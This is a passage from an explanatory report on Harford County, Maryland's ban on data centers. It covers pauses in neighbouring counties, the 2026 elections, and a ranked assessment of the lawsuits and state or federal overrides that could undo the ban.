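There is much less evidence that the rules will bring in data centers that a county would otherwise have avoided. Data centers were legal in at least some parts of Frederick, Baltimore, Montgomery, Howard and Anne Arundel counties before the pause, so rules like Baltimore County's draft would make the law stricter there. In Harford, data centers were already presumed to be prohibited, and similar rules would have made the law looser. The experience of the other five counties therefore doesn't show whether Harford's council would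 have adopted such rules.

The extensions are some evidence against the prediction. Prince George's had a finished report and Baltimore County a detailed draft, yet both chose to wait longer. But all four extensions came between July and September of an election year, when few incumbents wanted to vote for data centers. The better test will come in 2027, when the pauses in Calvert, Queen Anne's, Washington, Frederick, Caroline and Worcester counties are all due to end by late July.

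### What the counties gained by waiting

The clearest benefit of the pauses in Prince George's and Baltimore counties is that anyone there can read and dispute what the task force or the planners found. Harford County has a permanent ban but no published county study to support it.

The pauses also gave the state time to act. David Lapp, who represents Maryland's residential utility customers, told Inside Climate News that "moratoriums are useful" because regulators have not finished the rules that would protect households from data center costs. State Senator Katie Fry Hester pointed out that the state's new data center registry, which will list energy and water use, does not start until January 2027. A ban gives the state the same time, but it does not require the county to study the new information.

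A pause can also help a county bargain. Frederick's master developer made its $110 million offer two months into the second pause and wanted the county to freeze the rules for eight years in return. Such a freeze is worth more to a developer when the rules are about to change. The two sides had probably begun talking before July, though, so the pause may only partly explain the offer.

A pause usually carries less legal risk than a ban, since a landowner who must wait a year has lost less than one who can never build. Maryland counties also have more freedom to impose a pause than Virginia counties do. Loudoun County's attorney told its board that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV*.

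Waiting also has drawbacks. The developer in Baltimore County that was close to a deal in early 2026 may now have to hold its site for almost two years, and the operator could go elsewhere. Either outcome would suit residents who want no data centers at all.

### The primaries and the November elections

The biggest change came in Calvert County. Commissioners rejected a moratorium 3-2 in April, and another attempt failed on a 2-2 tie on June 16, according to The BayNet's *Calvert BOCC discusses the data center moratorium*. A week later, Republican primary voters removed all three commissioners who had voted no in April.

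Kenneth Lee, Patti Stueckler and Jason Scaggs won their primaries, according to WTOP's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries*. Lee ran on the slogan "Stop the Data Centers" and had no opponent in November. Stueckler also campaigned against data centers. Scaggs criticized the county's secrecy but was open to a data center at the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant.

In August, Amazon withdrew its plan for seven buildings near the plant. The commissioners, including the three who had lost their primaries, then voted unanimously for a six-month pause. Voters had changed the county's policy before any of the primary winners took office, although Amazon's withdrawal also made the vote easier.

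In Frederick, Council President Brad Young finished third in a Democratic primary for two at-large seats. Young told Nachman that the council had done "a great job" by confining data centers to one area with tough regulations. Tiffany Grant, a newcomer who opposed enlarging the zone, finished first. Louisa Conklin, who wanted to reverse the enlargement, won the primary in the district that includes the campus. The political action committee Momentum Maryland spent more than $43,000 on mailers for Young, Knapp and Conklin's opponent. Of the three, only Knapp won.

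The pattern held only partly in November. Grant and Conklin both won, according to the election-night count in *Frederick County Voters Decide Local Leadership as Maryland Election Results Take Shape* (Gibson, 2026), but so did Fitzwater, who had supported the larger zone, and three of the five council members who had voted for the zoning bill. After the primary, former council member Kai Hagen had predicted that the council majority was "virtually guaranteed" to turn against data centers. Whether it does now depends largely on two other new members, Jamie Shopland and Christian Benford, and on whether the returning members change their minds.

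In Baltimore County, Democrat Shawn McIntosh, who had called for a ban, unseated Republican incumbent Nino Mangione (Bansil 2026, *MAGA candidates Mangione and Fazenbaker lose as Democrats reshape Baltimore County Council*). The data center issue may have helped McIntosh, but Democrats did well across the country that day. Ruberg and Fenton found that many Frederick County residents had voted partly on national issues (2026, *In increasingly blue Frederick County, voters echo national anger, calls for change*). The June primaries are better evidence of the effect of data centers on voting, because voters were choosing between members of the same party.

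A Zenith Research poll, which WCBM reported in August, found that 75 percent of Marylanders surveyed were concerned about data centers, including more than 60 percent each of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Those who were concerned did not necessarily want a ban, and most candidates who benefited from the issue promised pauses or stricter rules.

### Whether anyone has followed Harford

Cassilly expected other counties to ban data centers eventually, but none appears to have done so by early December. Bansil reported in mid-September that Harford was still the only county with a ban, and Anne Arundel rejected one a week later. McIntosh will have one vote on Baltimore County's council. In Prince George's, Krystal Oriadha wanted a full ban but could not get enough support.

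Maryland Governor Wes Moore proposed data center regulations in September but no statewide pause or ban, according to Willis and Wintrode (2026), in *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*. Mike Tidwell of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network told WTOP that he expects more than one bill for a statewide moratorium or ban when the legislature meets in January.

Calvert could be the next county to decide. Its pause expires at the end of February 2027, and county officials have said their options range from zoning changes to an outright ban.

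## Whether the ban could be overturned

Nobody appears to have sued Harford County over the ban by early December 2026, although the Maryland Tech Council had warned of lawsuits. County council members were open to changing the wording. A telephone company covered by the ban might well win a case. The owner of Mountain Branch probably would not, and a hyperscale developer would have trouble building even after winning in court. The state legislature could override the ban completely, as it recently did with county bans on solar farms, but it has shown little interest in doing the same for data centers.

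### What a developer would gain by winning

If a judge struck down Bill 26-011, the old zoning code would apply again. Data centers were already presumed to be prohibited under that code, so a developer would still have to persuade the planning director to treat a hyperscale campus like one of the listed uses.

The old presumption could help the county even before trial. A plaintiff in federal court has to show that winning would fix the injury. Billboard companies have lost cases on this point because a second rule, which they had not successfully challenged, would still have barred their signs. Bill Vasilakopoulos, the owner of Mountain Branch, could reply that the ban took away his chance at a favorable ruling from the planning director. His case would be stronger if he also challenged the old presumption.

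Paquette argues that a federal ruling against the ban would leave Harford worse off than if it had passed nothing, because every later developer could cite the ruling. That seems too pessimistic. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and if the bill were struck down as too vague, the council could pass a clearer one. A ruling would seriously hurt the county only if it held that Harford could not exclude data centers at all, because the old presumption would then be invalid too.

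### An undefined term

A law violates the due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. Bill 26-011 bans data centers without defining them. Paquette told CBS News that a judge "will ask Harford County to define what a data center is" and that the bill would not provide a definition.

The county could look to state tax law, which defines a data center as one or more buildings used to house computer systems, storage equipment and related infrastructure that organizations use to handle "large amounts of data." A 2026 proposal, House Bill 1534, repeated that definition and would have had the Maryland Department of the Environment regulate noise from the buildings it covers. The definition clearly covers a hyperscale campus but arguably not an ordinary office, because an office's main purpose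 is to house people.

The zoning code defines a "data processing center" much more broadly, which helps the county less, and a developer's lawyer would point out that the bill adopts neither definition. Still, judges generally prefer a reasonable reading that keeps a law valid over a broad one that would invalidate it.

The developer's bigger problem is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it for being vague as applied to others. The Court also allowed business regulations to be vaguer than criminal laws. Vasilakopoulos proposed a hyperscale data center campus, so he could hardly claim not to know whether the ban applied to him.

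A telephone company planning a switching station or a hospital enlarging its server room could truthfully make that claim. If one of them won, the judge would probably read the ban narrowly or forbid the county to apply it to that building. The residents who campaigned against Mountain Branch would still have what they asked for.

### The emergency label

Vasilakopoulos objected that officials had known about his proposal for too long to call it an emergency. The charter requires an emergency bill to describe the emergency "in clear and specific terms," so a court could examine whether this bill did.

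A developer in California is making a similar argument against Imperial County's moratorium. California law allows this kind of emergency ordinance only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer says community opposition does not qualify. At a hearing on July 28, the judge pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified its moratorium, according to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Harford's charter has no wording about immediacy, which gives its council more discretion.

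The argument would also come too late to help anyone in Harford. The ban had more than enough votes to pass as an ordinary bill, which would have taken effect by the end of August. A judge who found no emergency could strike only the emergency clause. A false claim of emergency might void the whole bill, but the council could then pass it again.

A missed public notice or a failure to reprint the amended bill would be more serious. Virginia's Court of Appeals ruled against the rezoning beside the Manassas battlefield over similar errors. Press accounts of Harford's hearings mention no such errors.

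### Free speech

WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) calls a First Amendment challenge to blanket bans "conceivable, if creative," and says some litigants may try it. Paquette's page overstates this by crediting the firm with finding such challenges "viable."

The theory compares data centers to cable television systems. In *Los Angeles v. Preferred Communications* (1986), a cable company sued after the city refused to let it use utility poles. The Supreme Court held that the company's business involved First Amendment interests. By analogy, a ban on data centers restricts the equipment that carries people's messages, including their questions to AI chatbots and perhaps the answers. The ruling offers only modest support, because the Court sent the case back for more evidence without deciding whether Los Angeles had broken the law.

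A developer might find *Schad v. Borough of Mount Ephraim* (1981) more useful. A small New Jersey borough had banned live entertainment everywhere and defended the ban partly by saying that people could find live entertainment nearby. The Supreme Court struck the ban down. If a data center counted as a form of expression, Harford could not easily defend its ban by pointing to the many data centers in Virginia.

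A First Amendment challenge would be difficult because it would be hard to show that a data center is a form of expression. A live show plainly is, but a data center stores payroll records, medical scans and family photographs along with people's opinions, and its owner usually doesn't choose any of it. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore that was being used for prostitution, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. Harford similarly banned data centers because of their power use, noise and size, and the ban doesn't stop anyone in the county from reading a website or using a chatbot.

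Paquette lists "overbreadth" as a separate risk, meaning that the ban covers harmless facilities along with harmful ones. Federal courts apply that doctrine almost entirely to laws that restrict speech, so an overbreadth challenge would probably fail along with the rest of the speech argument. Other laws are not usually invalid just because they cover more than they need to.

### The golf course owner's complaint

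Vasilakopoulos told the council that he was "the target of this legislation." Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reported on federal lawsuits in which developers elsewhere make the same complaint, alleging that new moratoriums were "expressly targeting" them.

He has some evidence, because the campaign for the ban began as opposition to his project. He could bring a "class of one" claim if he could show that the county had treated a similar landowner better for no good reason. The Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), where a village had demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner and only 15 feet from the others.

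The ban applies to all developers in every zoning district, and Cassilly said several parties had approached his administration. The closest comparison is the Carsins Run Road facility, which the county allowed to expand in 2022, but it was decades old and draws a small fraction of the power. Councils often pass general laws after one alarming proposal, and courts do not normally treat that as singling someone out.

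The broader due process claim is that the ban is arbitrary. Since *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), federal courts have upheld zoning unless it has no substantial relation to public health, safety or welfare. The county has not published its studies, but that matters less in court than it did at the hearing, because the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that lawmakers can rely on "rational speculation" without supporting data. A council member could reasonably have believed that hyperscale data centers strain the grid and disturb their neighbors.

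The ban is hardest to justify for a quiet, self-powered data center campus on industrial land. A judge might well think the county should have allowed one, but the legal test is so lenient that this would not be enough to strike down the law.

### Lost value and the right to build

The US and Maryland constitutions require the government to pay for property it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking if it burdens the owner severely enough. The clearest case is a rule that leaves an owner with no economically beneficial use of the land. If some beneficial use remains, federal courts weigh the owner's financial loss and reasonable expectations when investing, along with the nature of the government's action.

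Mountain Branch is still in use as a golf course. A data center company might have paid many times what the land is worth for golf, but Vasilakopoulos never had the right to build a data center there, because the code did not permit them even before the ban. He could have made that profit only if the council had changed the law. WilmerHale expects such claims to need "extraordinary facts," such as an outright ban on existing data centers. Harford would create those facts if it tried to use the ban to close the data center on Carsins Run Road.

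An owner can sometimes avoid a new zoning law by showing a "vested right" to build under the old one. In Maryland, before the law changes, the owner must have a valid permit and have started using it on the land, visibly enough for the neighbors to notice. Buying the land or paying engineers is not enough. Vasilakopoulos had not even filed a formal application.

A developer would have a stronger claim against the ban if it held a zoning permit confirming that its data center was allowed by right, but no developer in Harford has one. In a North Carolina lawsuit, ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after Chatham County issued it such a permit. The company argues that state law therefore protects it from the county's later moratorium.

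### The landfill on Gravel Hill Road

Harford County has already spent 30 years in court over an emergency zoning bill that blocked an unpopular project. *Maryland Reclamation Associates, Inc. v. Harford County, Maryland* (Booth, 2020), the opinion that ended the case in the state courts, describes the dispute.

In August 1989, Maryland Reclamation Associates agreed to buy about 62 acres on Gravel Hill Road for a rubble landfill, which takes construction debris. The county council voted 4-3 to include the site in its waste plan, and the state gave the project preliminary approval. The company completed the purchase on February 9, 1990, for $732,500. Four days later, a new council president and another member introduced a resolution to remove the site from the plan.

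In early 1991 the council passed Bill 91-10, introduced as an emergency bill. It required a rubble landfill to have at least 100 acres and a 1,000-foot buffer, so the company could no longer build its landfill without a variance (an exception to the zoning rules for a particular property). In June the council passed a resolution declaring that the company's site did not comply with county law.

An appeals court voided the first resolution because the state controlled waste plans and landfill permits. A trial judge voided the second because the council, acting as a legislature, had tried to interpret its own laws and apply them to a single site. Bill 91-10 survived, and in 2010 Maryland's highest court rejected all of the company's remaining arguments against applying it. According to the 2010 opinion published by Maryland Courts, the company had also argued for zoning estoppel, a doctrine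 that can protect owners who spent money relying on what officials told them, even if they have no vested right.

The company then sued for compensation, and a Harford jury awarded it more than $45 million, according to Berger's (2019) opinion at an earlier stage of the appeal. Maryland's highest court threw out the award in 2020 because the company had never told the county's Board of Appeals that Bill 91-10 left its land with no beneficial use. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Conduit Street, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Local Zoning Authority*, 2020).

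The case is encouraging for the county in one respect. Bill 91-10, a general zoning rule, held up even against a company that already had a place in the county's plan and preliminary state approval when it bought its land. Bill 26-011 is also a general rule, and Mountain Branch had neither advantage.

Harford could still owe a landowner money for a ban. The county kept its $45 million because the company had skipped a step, and the court never decided whether Bill 91-10 had taken the property. Another owner could avoid that problem by going to the Board of Appeals first. The case is also a poor guide to the emergency question, since none of the arguments Booth describes depended on the bill's emergency status.

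Harford's council members also sit as the Board of Appeals, so Vasilakopoulos would have to bring a state takings claim to the body that voted 7-0 for the ban. The landfill company argued that going to the board would be futile, but in 1996 the court told it to do so because a judge could review the result. Federal due process claims and some challenges to a law as written can go straight to court, but federal takings claims still need a final decision from the county.

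The board can also help the county avoid a takings claim by granting a variance when a zoning rule would otherwise take someone's property. Paquette's draft would prohibit variances from its ban. He meant to close a loophole, but the prohibition could make a takings claim easier to win.

### Banning a lawful business everywhere

A township just across the border in Pennsylvania would have much more trouble defending this ban than Harford County does in Maryland. Pennsylvania courts presume that a municipality must allow every legitimate business somewhere within its borders, and a total ban is invalid unless the municipality can justify it. A developer who wins such a case can often get permission to build on the proposed site. Townships that oppose data centers therefore tend to allow them in one district, under strict rules.

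Maryland's courts do not appear to have adopted that presumption. Zoning codes in Maryland commonly prohibit every use they do not list, which already excludes some lawful businesses from whole counties. A developer could ask a Maryland court to follow Pennsylvania, and a countywide ban on a large and growing industry would be a good test case. The county could answer that its concern about electricity applies in every district, and that such a large change in zoning law should come from the legislature.

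This argument would hurt Harford most if it succeeded, because it would undo both the ban and the old presumption against data centers.

### Federal law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrides state and local rules that effectively prohibit a telecommunications service, which the act defines as sending information without changing it. A hyperscale AI data center also stores and transforms information. WilmerHale thinks the act fits "carrier hotels," buildings where networks connect to one another, better.

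A telephone company would have a fairly strong federal claim if Harford County used the ban to block a new facility like Verizon's on Carsins Run Road, which routes long-distance telephone traffic.

The Federal Communications Commission has asked for comments on whether it can use the act against state regulation of AI. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that the law prohibits rules that "effectively prohibit infrastructure builds." If the commission extended the act to cover AI data centers, opponents would sue, and the definition would be their best argument.

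Two other federal legal arguments look weaker. A developer could claim that the ban burdens interstate commerce more than it helps the county, but the ban applies equally to Maryland and out-of-state companies, and WilmerHale calls such claims difficult to prove. A developer could also argue that the ban conflicts with the Federal Power Act, which reserves wholesale electricity markets for federal regulators, but a zoning ban does not set prices or dictate power plants' bids.

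Congress could override county bans. According to Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*, it had yet to pass any meaningful legislation on the industry in 2026, although the White House was trying to speed up construction. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a national moratorium on new data centers, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. An executive order can open federal land to data centers, but it cannot override a county's zoning unless a law authorizes it.

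### How Maryland overrode counties on solar farms

The state gives Harford its zoning power and can take part of it back. It did so for solar farms in 2025, after counties had spent years restricting them with moratoriums and special zoning.

The law that took effect on July 1, 2025, generally bars counties from banning solar generating stations or rejecting site plans that meet the state's standards. It also requires them to treat projects of five megawatts or less as a permitted use. *MD General Assembly Limits Local Zoning Authority on Energy, Housing*, by the Baltimore law firm Semmes, Bowen & Semmes, describes a trend of the legislature overriding local zoning that conflicts with statewide goals. The firm's other main example is a requirement that counties and towns allow small second homes on single-family lots.

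When the state acted on solar, it had long controlled the siting of large power plants, and counties were already "largely preempted" in that area, according to *Utility Relief Act Takes Center Stage* (2026) from Conduit Street, the Maryland Association of Counties' news site. The state has no similar siting permit for data centers. Route Fifty's *In 2026, more data center regulations could be coming in Maryland* (2026) reported that the state had no cohesive policy and that local zoning mostly decided which projects went ahead.

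The 2025 law also stops counties from requiring special zoning approvals for other kinds of generating stations that need state approval. At Mountain Branch, a developer might therefore get permission to build the campus's power plant over the county's objections but still be unable to build the data center next to it.

### What the legislature might do in 2027

No bill to override county bans on data centers is publicly known for the session that begins in January. The bills that failed in 2026 mostly went the other way:

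- House Bill 1534 would have stopped counties from approving data centers on much of the state's best farmland. No action is recorded after its March hearing was set.
- Maryland General Assembly's *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2025) would have halted construction statewide until the legislature dealt with building data centers alongside new or existing power plants. It appears to have stalled in committee.
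- House Bill 1411 would have required every jurisdiction with more than 10,000 residents to write a plan for managing data centers by 2027. The counties' association opposed it as a threat to local control, according to Conduit Street's *2026 End of Session Wrap-Up* (2026).

House Bill 1411 came closest to threatening Harford's ban. It would have required even counties with bans to write a plan, and a later legislature could then have required those plans to include a place to build data centers.

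Governor Wes Moore has moved toward tighter rules. On September 23, he signed an executive order on data center development and said he would work with the legislature to repeal the industry's sales tax exemption (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*). Because he wants to end the industry's main tax break, he seems unlikely to force data centers on unwilling counties in the same session.

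State Senator Mary Washington is drafting a three-year statewide pause on approvals for data centers of 10 megawatts or more, according to Focal News' *Maryland Sen. Mary Washington Proposes Three-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026). She wants a single state standard so that developers cannot look for the county with the weakest rules. The pause would reinforce Harford's ban at first, but the state rules that followed might replace county rules. A uniform standard strict enough for Frederick could still be looser than Harford's ban.

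The state is probably less likely to overturn Harford's ban while few counties copy it, because developers can still build elsewhere in Maryland. If ten counties banned data centers, developers would have few places left to build, and legislators who wanted the tax revenue would have a reason to override the bans, much as they did with solar. Activists who hope to spread the ban across Maryland may therefore do better with a state law than with a series of county bans.

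### How lawsuits elsewhere have gone

Most local restrictions seem to go unchallenged. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) counted pauses in at least 24 Georgia jurisdictions and 34 Michigan communities by April. By August, more than 100 local governments nationwide had adopted bans or other restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Reports describe only a few lawsuits.

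The developers' clearest success was in Hill County, Texas, where officials had voted 3-2 for a one-year moratorium. A company called RCM Hill sued for $100 million, arguing in part that the county had taken its property, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The commissioners repealed the moratorium within weeks and replaced it with a review process. The company then dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

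The Hill County case is a poor guide to Harford because it largely concerned the limited powers of Texas counties. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) explains that, according to the complaint, Texas counties can act only where state law authorizes them, and no law authorized a moratorium. Maryland's charter counties plainly have the power to zone. But the case shows that a small government may give in long before a judge rules.

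*Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*, by the law firm Napoli Shkolnik, describes three more disputes. A developer has asked a New Jersey court to overturn Andover Township's outright ban so it can build on a former airport. That ban may be the closest match to Harford's, though a New Jersey ruling would not bind a Maryland court. In Kentucky, Cave City passed a one-year moratorium days after a developer submitted plans for a 1.2-gigawatt campus, and the developer has filed two lawsuits. A cryptocurrency mining company is suing Hawkins County, Tennessee, over a ban on its business, claiming the ban violates due process and equal protection.

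As far as is known, none of these cases has produced a final ruling on whether a local government may ban data centers. The plaintiffs with the strongest claims had already obtained a permit, submitted a plan or spent millions of dollars. Harford banned data centers before any developer had filed an application, which may be its best legal protection.

### The risks in order

The table ranks the threats to the ban by how likely each is to succeed and how much it would change. The rankings are rough because no Maryland court has considered a ban like Harford's.

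| Route | Chance of success | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| State law overriding county bans | Low in 2027, higher if many counties pass bans | Could open Harford to hyperscale data centers |
| Suit over a telephone exchange or server room | Good, if the county tried to apply the ban to one | Would exempt that facility and perhaps others like it |
| Pennsylvania's rule against total exclusion | Low | Would undo the ban and the old presumption |
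| Due process or equal protection suit by a developer | Low | Could void the ban, and possibly the old presumption |
| Error in procedure or a false emergency | Low | Little, since the council could pass the ban again |
| Taking of property at Mountain Branch | Very low | Payment or a variance for one owner |
| Free speech | Very low | Could void the ban |
| Federal override for AI data centers | Very low without a new law | Could void the ban |

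Even a weak lawsuit could be expensive. Federal law generally lets people who win civil rights cases recover their legal fees, so Harford could end up paying a telephone company's lawyers over a building that nobody meant to ban. The council would be wise to add a definition and an exemption for small facilities before anyone sues, which could avoid most of that risk. It could still amend the law after a suit began. Under *Lackey v. Stinnie*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff who had won only a temporary order by then would usually not be entitled to fees.
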